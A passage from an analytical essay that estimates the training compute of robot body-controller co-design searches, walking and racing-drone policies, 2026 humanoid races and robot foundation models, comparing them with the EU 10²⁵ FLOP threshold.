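Xie, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *The Morphology-Control Trade-Off*, used the same simulator and tried to measure the trade in FLOP. They described bodies by four features: the variety of their materials, how well connected their blocks are, their symmetry, and how widely their actuators are spread. They divided each feature into three levels, which gave 81 combinations, and generated one body for each. They trained a network for every body on three tasks of increasing difficulty, then counted the operations the network needs to turn one set of sensor readings into commands. They concluded that there was "a clear trade-off" between the complexity of the body and the complexity of the controller at equal performance.

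Their own figures give this little support. They fitted the equation

reward = b₀ + b₁ × body complexity + b₂ × controller operations

to the results for each task. It explained 19 percent of the variation in reward for walking, 3 percent for walking towards a target that switches sides, and 19 percent for crossing obstacles. Both b₁ and b₂ were positive in all three tasks. Xie and colleagues see a trade-off in the fact that the equation predicts the same reward for a simpler body with a costlier controller. But any equation of this form with two positive coefficients has that property, so it would appear even if no body had ever made a controller's job easier.

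A more basic problem is that the operation count doesn't measure how hard a body is to control. All the networks had the same two hidden layers of 256 units, so the count varies only with the number of sensor readings and actuator commands. A body with 74 readings and ten actuators would have a network with 74 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 10 = 87,040 connections, which needs about 174,000 operations per decision. A smaller body with 50 readings and six actuators would need about 160,000. The 8 percent difference comes from the number of parts in each body and would be the same if the smaller body were much harder to control. Zhang objects that two bodies with equally many blocks and actuators get the same count even if one needs only a simple rhythm and the other collapses without feedback. A real test would train networks of several sizes for each body and find the smallest that reaches a given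 reward.

Tao, Nabae and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the network in *Co-Design of Neural and Muscle Network Based on Embodied Perceptron Representation*. Their simulated robot has wheels in front and two legs behind, each with ten artificial muscles. A search adjusted the muscles and the network together, and the robot learned to walk with a single neuron in the network's hidden layer. Without the designed muscles, it needed as many as 16 neurons to walk about as well. The muscles account for the difference because each one pulls back when a joint stretches it, with a force that grows as the square of the stretch. They therefore turn joint angles into corrective forces, which a controller would otherwise have to do.

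This comes closer to a real exchange between body and controller, but while the search had fewer network parameters to set, it also had to set 14 lever arms and 10 stiffnesses for the muscles. Saving 15 neurons is also trivial for any modern processor, and the front wheels presumably made balancing easier than it would be for a robot on two legs.

### Measuring the body's part in bits

In *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, Zahedi and Ay (2013) try to measure the body's contribution to behaviour directly. They argue that the controller's complexity is the wrong measure. A passive walker computes nothing, while BigDog, a four-legged robot that can keep its footing on very slippery ground, has a computer on board, yet both owe much to their bodies. They also reject the amount of information a controller gathers, which Touchette and Lloyd measured. A factory arm that repeats a programmed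 movement gathers very little information, but its body also contributes little, because engineers have built and programmed it to suppress every unintended effect.

Zahedi and Ay instead examine how the state of the world, which for them includes the robot's body, changes from one moment to the next. Let W be the present state, W′ the next state, A the controller's action, and n the number of possible states. Their two measures are

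M₁ = 1 − I(W′; A | W) / log n

M₂ = I(W′; W | A) / log n

The term I(W′; A | W) is the information that the action adds about the next state once the present state is known. If it adds nothing, M₁ is 1, which attributes the next state entirely to the body and its surroundings. The term I(W′; W | A) is the information that the present state adds about the next state once the action is known. If the action alone determines the next state, M₂ is 0, which attributes none of it to the body.

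The two measures can disagree completely. In one of Zahedi and Ay's examples, a controller keeps a pendulum turning at about one revolution per second. If the controller tolerates large deviations in speed, it stops acting after about two seconds and inertia keeps the pendulum turning. M₁, calculated from the sensor readings, is then about 1, and M₂ is 0.54, its highest value in the experiment. If the controller instead corrects the speed at every step, M₂ falls almost to 0, as expected, but M₁ stays near 1. M₁ stays high because the controller follows a fixed rule without noise. The pendulum's state therefore determines the action, so the action adds no information even though it drives the motion. Zahedi and Ay regard neither measure as final.

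Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues applied the second measure, in bits, to a simulated person hopping on the spot. They compared a leg powered by a realistic muscle with one powered by a simplified muscle, whose force changes in proportion to its speed, and one powered by an electric motor. All three hopped to the same height. The body's contribution was 7.2 bits with the realistic muscle and about 5.0 bits with each of the others. The realistic muscle scored higher only while the leg was on the ground, and its score peaked when the leg was most compressed. In the air, all three scored the same because only gravity and inertia determined how they moved.

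So gravity and inertia count towards the score whether or not they help with the task, and a falling stone would also score several bits. Zhang makes the more general point that a body can take part in the flow of information without contributing to the task.

The hopping study also shows that such bits are a poor measure of computation. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that hopping takes about twenty times less information to control with a muscle than with a motor. But both controllers in their own simulation need only a few operations per update. The muscle's reflex multiplies the measured force by one constant and adds another, which takes two operations. The motor's controller compares the leg's position and speed with a stored recording and combines the two errors, which takes five. At 1,000 updates per second, the muscle saves 3,000 FLOP per second.

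### What it costs to find a good body

All these experiments start from bodies that a person or a search has already found. The search can take far more compute than training a controller for the resulting body. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* that even a minor change to a body can make its old controller useless, so evaluating a candidate typically means training a new controller from scratch. Searching for a body and its controller together, known as co-design, therefore takes roughly the compute needed to train one controller multiplied by the number of bodies tried. Each of Zhang's searches tried 60 bodies and used 36 million time steps, compared with 600,000 for a single body.

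Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, ran a much larger search. It began with 576 simulated animals, each with a round head and jointed limbs, and repeatedly took four, copied the best one with a mutation, and trained the copy. Each run trained about 4,000 bodies for 5 million interactions with the environment each, or 20 billion in total, and used 1,152 processors for just under 16 hours. Even if every processor performed 10¹¹ operations per second, which is a generous assumption, the run took less than 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a search can multiply the compute needed for a small controller by thousands and still use little by the standards of large AI models.

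Gupta and colleagues evolved bodies in three environments: flat ground, rough terrain, and rough terrain where the body also had to push a box to a target. They then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them from scratch on eight other tasks, such as climbing a slope and manipulating a ball. The bodies that had evolved to push boxes over rough terrain did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. With a fifth of the training, they did better on all eight, and by a wider margin.

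This is strong evidence that a good body makes a controller easier to train. Only the bodies differed, while the tasks, learning method and amount of training stayed the same, which was not true of the evidence from the MIT walker. Gupta and colleagues attribute the advantage to bodies that are more stable and use less energy. Later generations also learned faster than earlier ones, although the search selected bodies only for their final performance. The researchers saw this as a bodily version of the Baldwin effect, the idea in biology that evolution gradually makes it quicker to acquire what earlier generations had to learn slowly.

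Faster learning over the generations isn't always due to better bodies, though. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* describes a search in which robots inherit controllers as well as bodies. As a check, each new robot in another version of the search had a random body and inherited only its controller. The improvement from learning still grew over the generations, but less steeply than when the bodies evolved too. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem in their eight new tasks by training every controller from scratch.

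### Fast learners and good learners

A body that learns fast may not be the one that performs best in the end. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, separated the two by fitting a curve to the learning of each body:

reward = A × tanh(αC / 3,000)

Here C is the number of training rounds, and most bodies stopped improving within 3,000. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so A is the highest reward the body can reach, and α is how fast it gets there. Among 250 of the best block robots in a carrying task, the correlation between A and α was only 0.05, so a body's learning speed barely predicted its highest reward.

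Suppose one body has A = 6 and α = 4, and another has A = 10 and α = 1.5. After 1,000 rounds, a common place to stop, the first has a reward of 5.2 and the second 4.6, so a search that stopped there would keep the first. After 3,000 rounds, the first is at 6.0 and the second at 9.1. The amount of training a body saves depends on the level of performance required. The first body reaches a reward of 5 after about 900 rounds, compared with 1,100 for the second. The second reaches 8 after about 2,200 rounds, and the first never does. A forecaster who measured the saving on an easy task and assumed the same factor for a hard one could be wrong even about which body needs less training.

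Song and colleagues found that searches with short training favoured fast learners, and that the average speed of learning rose over the generations. With full training, the speed stayed roughly constant. They therefore attribute the Baldwin effect that Gupta and colleagues reported to stopping the training too early, and they note that the learning curves in that study were still rising when training ended. This explanation is plausible, though Song and colleagues used soft robots and Gupta and colleagues used rigid ones. It challenges the idea that evolution generally produces fast learners, but it doesn't overturn the result on the eight new tasks, where some bodies learned faster and better than others within the training they had.

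The same work describes a way to reduce the training this search requires. The program starts each generation with 500 rounds of training, then compares the learning speed of the likely survivors with that of the whole population. If the survivors are more than 10 percent faster, it trains all the bodies for another 100 rounds and checks again, up to a limit of 2,000 rounds. Depending on the task, this cut the average training per body by 65 to 81 percent compared with training each for 3,000 rounds, and the search found bodies about as good. The total training still grows with the number of bodies tried.

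### Keeping the old controller

A more radical way to save computation is to let a mutated body keep its parent's controller and improve both as the search goes on. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, tested this on a problem small enough to work out the answer first. A grid of three by three cells allows 1,305,840 usable block robots, and they trained a small network for every one. By a generous standard, 308 of these bodies were near-optimal. Three methods of joint search, each run 100 times, found a near-optimal body in only 17, 22 and 13 runs.

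In 78, 38 and 57 runs respectively, changing a single block of the final body would have given it more potential. The searches missed these improvements because a controller that suits the old body usually drives the new one badly, so the search discards the new body before its controller can adapt. When Mertan and Cheney supplied each body's potential from their catalogue, a search with half the population and a tenth of the generations consistently found near-optimal bodies, though building the catalogue had taken 1.3 million training runs.

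Joint search may have one advantage. For two of the five best bodies, Mertan and Cheney could not match the joint search's controller by training a new one for the finished body, even over 10,000 generations. They suggest that practising on a series of different bodies helped the controller avoid dead ends. They concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the successful controllers were the best from 300 long searches. But if the effect is real, training a controller from scratch can also lead researchers to underestimate a body.

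A designer can also choose more carefully among the bodies a search has already produced. Zhang took those within 5 percent of the highest reward and picked the one that did best under the wave, which requires only a few short tests. In all eight searches that offered a choice, this selected a different body from the one with the highest reward, and the reward was at most 0.10 lower. In six or seven of the eight, depending on the test, the chosen body also did better under waves that weren't used to choose it. But one chosen body's reward fell from 9.05 to 2.02 when Zhang retrained its network for longer, so a single training run doesn't reliably show what a body can do.

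### Who pays for the saving

Designing a body that reduces training for its users may itself have required a lot of training. Gupta and colleagues trained about 4,000 controllers in their search. If the resulting body halved the training needed for each new skill, users would have to train 8,000 skills to save as much compute as the search used. If the body cut the training to a fifth, they would have to train 5,000.

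Building more robots with the same body doesn't help reach that point sooner, because identical robots can share a controller, so a million of them need no more training than one. The search saves more training compute than it uses only if people keep teaching the body new skills, for instance because many laboratories adopt it as a standard.

Savings in run-time compute add up across robots. If a better body makes a network like those of Xie and colleagues unnecessary, a robot that makes 100 decisions per second saves about 17 million FLOP per second. A thousand such robots would have to run continuously for about 13 years to save the 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP used in a search, while a million would need five days. Mass production can therefore easily justify the search, but the saving would not appear in any figure for training compute.

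People can also find good bodies without using much compute. Collins and colleagues improved their passive walker by tinkering, and anyone can now copy its proportions without repeating that work. Such cases do save compute, but they require human labour instead. With physical robots, extra compute often saves labour, because building a new body takes much more effort than testing a new controller. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* reports that a search reached the same speeds in eight generations when each new robot could learn as it did in 21 generations without learning. The search with learning tested many more controllers, but the paper describes this as worthwhile because it would avoid building so many robots.

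The compute used to train a finished robot's controller therefore covers only part of what it took to develop the robot. For a body from Gupta and colleagues' search, it would leave out 3,999 of the 4,000 training runs. Animals' bodies also came from a long search, evolution, and Cotra's forecast included evolution's total computation as one of its estimates.

Whether the omission matters depends on the size of the controller. If compute grows fourfold each year and training one controller takes all the compute available to developers, a search that multiplies the compute needed by 4,000 delays a robot by six years. The small networks in these experiments need only a small part of the available compute, so their designers can search freely. A developer whose robot runs on a very large model can't retrain it for thousands of candidate bodies. They would have to design the body by hand, search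 with a smaller controller and hope the resulting body suits the large one, or reuse the same model from one body to the next, as the joint searches did when they discarded so many promising bodies.

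## Training compute of walking and flying robots

Most of today's running and flying robots have a body that engineers designed by hand and a small neural network that learned to control it in simulation. The training runs described here took between 46 seconds and an hour on one to four graphics cards. Even on generous assumptions, each used less than 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of the European Union's threshold. Unlike passive walkers, these machines would soon fall or tumble if their controllers stopped, so the body alone does not explain the low figure.

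### Practising in simulation

Unlike a real robot, a simulated one can practise faster than real time, and nobody has to pick it up when it falls. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes training ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, to cross rough ground, slopes and stairs. The training took under 20 minutes on one graphics card, which simulated 4,096 copies of the robot at once.

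One network controls all the copies. Fifty times a second, it takes in each copy's speed, tilt, joint angles and last command, along with 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller in the joint drives the motor towards that angle. The simulator then calculates the robot's movement and reward. The reward is higher if the robot keeps to its commanded speed and heading, and lower if it collides with things, moves jerkily or strains its motors.

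The program updates the network after every 24 steps, or about half a second of simulated time. It uses proximal policy optimisation, a newer form of the actor-critic learning that the MIT biped used. This method limits how much each update can change the network, so one misleading batch of data does little harm. After 1,500 updates, the copies had together run for 147 million steps, equivalent to 34 days of walking, or 12 minutes per copy.

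The terrain gets more difficult as the robots improve. A copy of the robot that walks off the edge of its patch starts its next attempt on a harder patch, and one that covers less than half its target distance moves to an easier patch. Stair height increases from 5 cm to 20 cm.

A network trained in an unvarying simulation may rely on details that don't hold in reality. Rudin and colleagues therefore varied the ground friction between simulated robots, added noise to their sensor readings and shoved them every ten seconds. This technique, called domain randomisation, forces the network to find a gait that works across a range of conditions, which researchers hope includes the real ones. The real ANYmal climbed up and down stairs with the network unchanged, but its laser-based map of the ground was so imperfect that the researchers limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

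### An upper estimate in FLOP

The training time and the speed of the card give a ceiling on the compute. The card, an Nvidia RTX A6000, can perform at most about 38.7 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so twenty minutes comes to

1,200 × 3.87 × 10¹³ ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

This figure includes the physics simulation and assumes the card was never idle. Training for flat ground alone took under four minutes, so it used at most about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

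The learning itself probably took much less compute. Suppose the policy had hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, a common size for such controllers. With about 156 inputs and 12 outputs, it would have about 245,000 connections. Training also needs a critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward. Suppose it is the same size.

Rudin and colleagues trained on each batch of data five times. If running a network takes two operations per connection, and running and correcting it takes six, each of the 147 million steps takes about 16 million operations. The total is 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 5 percent of the ceiling. Running the finished policy on the robot would take about 490,000 operations per decision, or 25 million FLOP per second.

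### A drone that beat champions

A racing drone gets even less help from its body. Nothing in the shape of a four-propeller drone rights it when it tips, so a small flight controller has to correct its rotation continuously, whether the pilot is a person or a program. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone system that raced against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

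Swift's policy takes in 31 numbers describing the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next gate and the last command. Two layers of 128 units turn these into a total thrust and three rates of rotation. The network has about 21,000 connections and needs 42,000 FLOP per decision. One decision takes 8 milliseconds on the drone's processor, so the policy uses at most 5.2 million FLOP per second.

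Training ran for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on an RTX 3090. Fine-tuning ran for another 20 million steps, which would take about ten minutes at the same pace. The card peaks at about 35.6 trillion operations per second, so the full hour used at most 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

That figure doesn't include training a separate network that finds the gates in the camera images. Running this network also takes much more computation than running the policy that flies the drone. Its first layer alone, which applies eight filters of nine weights to 384 × 384 pixels, takes 21 million operations per image, about 500 times what the policy needs for a decision.

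Swift also needed some real data. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone for about 50 seconds, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, and added these differences to the simulator for fine-tuning. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensor noise, three rival methods without this data, including one trained with domain randomisation, could not complete a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair. When they gave the rivals the same data on sensor noise, all of them improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

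The body can't explain Swift's victories, because the champions flew drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion, with ballast in place of the computer. Swift's advantages were an inertial sensor, which measured acceleration the pilots could not feel, and a reaction time of 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert. The pilots had a faster camera and coped better with the unexpected. They could keep flying after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do, and a change in lighting could make Swift's gate detection fail.

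### From fifteen minutes to one

Humanoids are harder to keep upright than four-legged robots, but training them no longer takes more time. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies on one RTX 4090 card, then ran them on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1 (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*).

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, cut training time to 46 seconds on four H100 cards for a G1 walking over rough ground, though so far only in simulation. Their program trains a second network, called a world model, to predict how the robot will move. The program then uses this model to calculate how a small change to the policy would affect the reward over the next second, instead of inferring this from random trials. On a single H100, this method reached the target in 2.5 minutes, compared with about 9.5 minutes for Seo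 and colleagues' method.

| Training run | Robot | Hardware and time | Ceiling in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | ANYmal | one RTX A6000, 20 minutes | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | racing drone | one RTX 3090, about 60 minutes | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Seo and colleagues | G1 and T1 humanoids | one RTX 4090, 15 minutes | 7.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bohlinger and Peters | simulated G1 | four H100s, 46 seconds | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |

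The table assumes peak speeds of 82.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second for the RTX 4090 and 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each H100. If the runs on the other cards also used 16-bit arithmetic, their ceilings would be about four times higher. The shortest run has the highest ceiling because its cards are so fast. That ceiling is also the loosest, since Bohlinger and Peters explain that their training time depends mainly on how many small operations must run one after another, which leaves much of each card's capacity unused.

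Each of these figures covers one successful run, but developers also make many runs to choose rewards and settings. A thousand runs like that of Rudin and colleagues would take up to 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is still only 1/200,000 of the European threshold.

### The humanoid races of 2026

In August 2026 a humanoid called Tien Kung Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. All five robots in the final beat Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds, according to Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026). The robots steered themselves. Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026) reports that operators could only give the start command, except in two obstacle races.

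Results from the year before mixed remote-controlled and autonomous robots. Science and Technology Daily's *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (2025) describes a 100-metre final in which two remote-controlled robots took 22.08 and 24.53 seconds. An autonomous Tien Kung Ultra won with 21.50 seconds because a rule multiplied autonomous robots' times by 0.8. If 21.50 is the adjusted time, as this account suggests, the robot's unadjusted time was about 27 seconds.

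At the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026, a remote-controlled Lightning, a humanoid made by Honor, finished first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds (CGTN, 2026). The organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, so the title went to an autonomous Lightning that took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about 4 percent longer than the remote-controlled robot's unadjusted time. A remote operator typically supplies a speed and a direction, and the robot's own controller moves the legs. ANYmal's policy takes the same inputs. A remote-controlled run is therefore evidence that a robot can balance well, but not that it can find its way.

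At least one of the winners, a smaller model called Tien Kung Omni, learned to run in simulation. It won its 400-metre race leaning forward with its hands near its face. Xinhua's *Tien Kung Omni wins 400m race with a viral "shy run"* (2026) attributes this style to reinforcement learning rather than to the robot's programmers, but gives no figure for the compute. Even a thousand times the compute ceiling for Seo and colleagues' humanoids would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold.

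The bodies had also improved. Tien Kung Ultra's developers told Yicai Global that it had more powerful motors, a lighter build and better cooling than its predecessor. An engineer in PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026) says Honor's Lightning has legs about 95 cm long and liquid cooling. But Tien Kung Ultra's developers had also upgraded its motion control and replaced line-following with map-based navigation, so we can't tell from the race times alone how much of the improvement came from the body and how much from the software.

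Some of the improvement must be due to the hardware. The winning standing high jump rose from 0.95 metres in 2025 to 3.4 metres in 2026. To jump that much higher, a robot has to leave the ground with several times as much energy per kilogram, and no controller can supply energy that the motors lack. The body contributes a lot here, but it doesn't save any computation and may even make control harder. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at UCLA, points out in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) that balance, control and impacts all get much harder to manage as speed increases.

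The races also tested a narrow skill. Several sprinters, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026).

### Motors that a push can turn

A body can save some computation if its motors are easy to control and simulate. A gearbox with ratio n multiplies a motor's torque by n, but it also multiplies the motor's inertia, measured at the joint, by n². That is a factor of 36 for a ratio of 6, and 10,000 for a ratio of 100. When a foot hits the ground, the impact turns the motor backwards if the gear ratio is low, but if the ratio is high, the joint barely moves and the gears take the shock. Engineers call a motor back-drivable if a push on the joint can easily turn it.

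Low gearing also reduces friction, so the current in the motor is a good guide to the torque at the joint, and the controller can regulate force without a force sensor. It can then make the motor behave like a spring with a damper:

torque = k × (target angle − angle) − c × angular speed

Springy legs produce much the same forces mechanically. Computing them in software takes about five operations per joint per update, so 12 joints updated 1,000 times per second need about 60,000 FLOP per second. This is a negligible amount of computation, and it allows the leg's stiffness to change from one moment to the next.

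Low gearing makes a motor run hotter. A motor with a tenth of the gearing needs ten times the current for the same torque at the joint, and the same winding then gives off a hundred times the heat. Designers can reduce the heat by using wider motors, which produce more torque for the same current. They can also mount the motors close to the trunk to keep the legs light, so that the legs take less effort to swing and disturb the rest of the body less.

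The choice of motor can affect training. ANYmal's joints contain springs, which are hard to simulate, so Rudin and colleagues used an extra neural network to predict the motors' torque. This network became unstable if the simulator took steps longer than 5 milliseconds, so each decision required four simulation steps. They removed the extra network when they trained the Unitree A1, a smaller robot with different motors, but didn't report how much compute this saved.

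Cheap inertial sensors probably save more compute, as the earlier pendulum example suggests, because the robot doesn't have to estimate its tilt from camera images.

These robots still depend on active control rather than passive dynamics. Humanoids stay upright through constant small adjustments, and the blogger ameliakmichael notes that purpose-built controllers send these adjustments to the joints hundreds to thousands of times per second. Good motors and sensors make such feedback easier but don't replace it.

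### Changing the body or the controller alone

Domain randomisation comes close to testing one controller on many bodies. Bohlinger and Peters varied the robot's masses, friction, joint stiffness and motor delay, and the robot still fell in fewer than 1 percent of simulated episodes under a single policy. Feedback lets a robot tolerate variations in its body that a passive walker might not.

Rudin and colleagues also tried their training method on other simulated robots. It worked without changes on an older ANYmal and on an ANYmal carrying an arm that added about 20 percent to its weight. The A1, which weighs a quarter as much, needed different motor settings and smaller penalties for torque, and the two-legged Cassie needed an extra reward for standing on one foot. All of them learned to cross the same kinds of terrain, so the method doesn't depend on one exceptional body. But without separate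 compute figures for each robot, we can't tell which body was easiest to train.

Tien Kung Ultra won the 400-metre final at the 2026 Games in 38.15 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). The other three teams all used Honor's Lightning and finished in 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds. If those three teams wrote their own controllers, the small spread in their times would suggest that the body mattered more than the programming. But they may just as well have shared Honor's software, and this was only one race.

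Other experiments keep the body fixed and vary the controller. *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* (Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova, 2026) compares controllers for a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. When the goal was speed, the best networks from two training methods differed almost fiftyfold in parameter count but only 3 percent in performance. A rhythm generator with 36 parameters and no sensing reached about two thirds of the speed of a network with 10,065 parameters, and the difference was not statistically significant. A small controller is therefore enough for this body on this task, but it might also be enough for a worse body.

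The training method can greatly affect training time even when the body stays the same. Bohlinger and Peters' method was 3.8 times faster than that of Seo and colleagues on the same simulated robot and the same graphics card. Before Rudin and colleagues' work, training a robot to cross difficult terrain using terrain sensing took 82 to 120 hours, though on different computers.

Low training compute is therefore weak evidence that the body is replacing computation in the controller. The racing drone has almost no passive stability, yet its policy is smaller than the one assumed for ANYmal, and the upper bound on its training compute is of the same order. The drone and the walking robots both have tasks that suit simulation. The policy's inputs are at most a few hundred numbers, the reward is easy to calculate, and the simulator can supply as much practice as training requires. A better body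 could still reduce training further, as Gupta and colleagues' evolved bodies did, but halving a 20-minute run saves only ten minutes on one GPU.

The low figures show that a lack of raw computing power did not delay agile walking robots. Japan's Earth Simulator, the world's fastest computer when it opened in 2002, had a peak speed of about 40 trillion operations per second, roughly that of the A6000. Judged by operations alone, it could have completed Rudin and colleagues' training run in 20 minutes, and a thousand such runs in two weeks. But the training also relied on proximal policy optimisation, which dates from 2017, and a simulator from 2021. A forecaster in 2002 who relied only on the exact amount of compute needed for training would have expected such robots almost two decades too early.

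## Training compute of robots that handle objects

Robots that handle objects take far more compute to train than robots that walk. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training π0.5, a model that can tidy bedrooms and wipe kitchen counters, took 6.1 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than a million times the upper limit for ANYmal's walking policy. It is still very little compared with the largest language models, but the evidence mostly suggests that this gap has causes other than robots' bodies replacing computation.

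### A hundredfold gap

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that had handled objects on a real robot. It fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the five largest such models when they were released, and compared it with the trend for the largest AI models of any kind. In August 2025, the trend for robot models stood at about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1 percent of the 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest AI models.

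Both trends rise four- to fivefold a year, which puts robots about three years behind. They have not been catching up, since the gap in early 2018 was about 44-fold. The estimate is rough, because the 90 percent confidence interval for the robot trend alone allows a gap of anywhere from about 18-fold to nearly 400-fold.

Individual models vary widely around that trend. Of the six models in this table of Epoch AI's figures, the three from 2024 and 2025 are below 1 percent of the frontier trend, while the three older ones were above 1 percent when they were released.

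| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube hand | OpenAI | 2019 | 8.6 × 10²⁰ |
| PaLM-SayCan | Google | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| RT-2 | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| ALOHA Unleashed | Google DeepMind | 2024 | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² |
| GR00T-N1.5 | NVIDIA | 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ |

Training GR00T-N1.5 took about 0.25 percent of the compute indicated by the frontier trend, and π0.5 took about a tenth as much as GR00T-N1.5. RT-2, released two years before π0.5, took nine times as much compute as π0.5. Several of these models' developers also build much larger models, so Epoch AI doubts that they lacked access to compute.

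### Compute inherited from other models

Most of the recent entries are robot foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to control robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to π0.5 that shows how these models work. It starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, which Google trained to interpret images and text. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, called the action expert, uses its internal signals to produce a short sequence of movements. The inputs are camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". The robot carries out some of the movements, takes new images and repeats the process.

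Epoch AI counts all the training behind every parameter that affects the robot's actions. RT-2's figure therefore includes the training of the vision-language model it was built on, and of the separate vision and language models used to build that one. Training specifically for robots used much less compute. Epoch AI worked out this part for ten models, and the largest amount was about 10²³ FLOP, for GR00T-N1.5. More than four fifths of GR00T-N1.5's total compute was inherited from earlier training.

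This rule can raise a robot's figure without improving its movements. PaLM-SayCan tops the table because an unmodified large language model chose the robot's next step. The figure for a robot supervised by one of today's largest models would also include all of that model's compute. Anthropic has tested such supervision and found that it helps the strongest models with tasks the robot policy can't do alone, but somewhat reduces performance elsewhere.

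The count leaves out compute used to run simulations or generate training data. NVIDIA's Cosmos models, which generate video, supplied training data for GR00T-N1, the predecessor of N1.5. The largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about twenty times the figure for GR00T-N1. Only part of that compute should be attributed to GR00T-N1, because Cosmos has other uses, but leaving it all out hides the fact that compute replaced human labour. According to NVIDIA's *R²D²*, synthetic data let the company develop GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours instead of spending months collecting data by hand.

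The ceilings given earlier for walking robots include simulation. Excluding it, as Epoch AI does, would lower ANYmal's figure from 4.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to perhaps 2 × 10¹⁵, widening the gap with π0.5. Epoch AI's dataset also omits models whose compute it couldn't estimate to within a factor of about 30, including Google's Gemini Robotics.

### The models of 2026

Since Epoch AI drew its trend, developers have released several more capable models. Their compute has to be inferred from what is known about their size and training.

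π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. By the formula for language models, C = 6 × N × D, it would have to train on some 330 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B, a language model that Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, works out at about 16 trillion. π0.7 can also use a separate image model with 14 billion parameters, which draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later. If both models trained on equally many tokens, they would still need 88 trillion each. π0.7 is therefore very unlikely to come near the European threshold.

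Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present NVIDIA's DreamZero, which predicts a short video of what will happen next, together with the movements that would bring it about. It starts from a video generator with 14 billion parameters and was trained on robot data for 100,000 updates of 128 examples each. If each example is 10,000 tokens, which is only a guess, this stage took about 10²² FLOP. *Agentic World Action Models* (2026) describes training robot policies at a similar scale, on 8 to 32 H100 chips. Running 32 of them for a week at their rated speed would take 1.9 × 10²² FLOP.

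Epoch AI's finding that robots use little compute may no longer hold for the company Generalist AI. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) says the model had been training continuously for over eight months, but doesn't say on how many chips. In that time, about 1,200 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1 percent of the frontier in August 2026 if its earlier trend continued. A company that trains for eight months could plausibly own that many chips.

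### What these robots can do

Unless robots do their jobs well, low training compute isn't a sign that their bodies help. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged how well the best available robot did each of 14 tasks, 11 of which involve handling objects.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial production | picking varied items in warehouses |
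| Works in the laboratory | sorting packages on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Only fragments shown | assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

The three navigation tasks had all reached pilot use or production. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation requires less precision, since a robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass.

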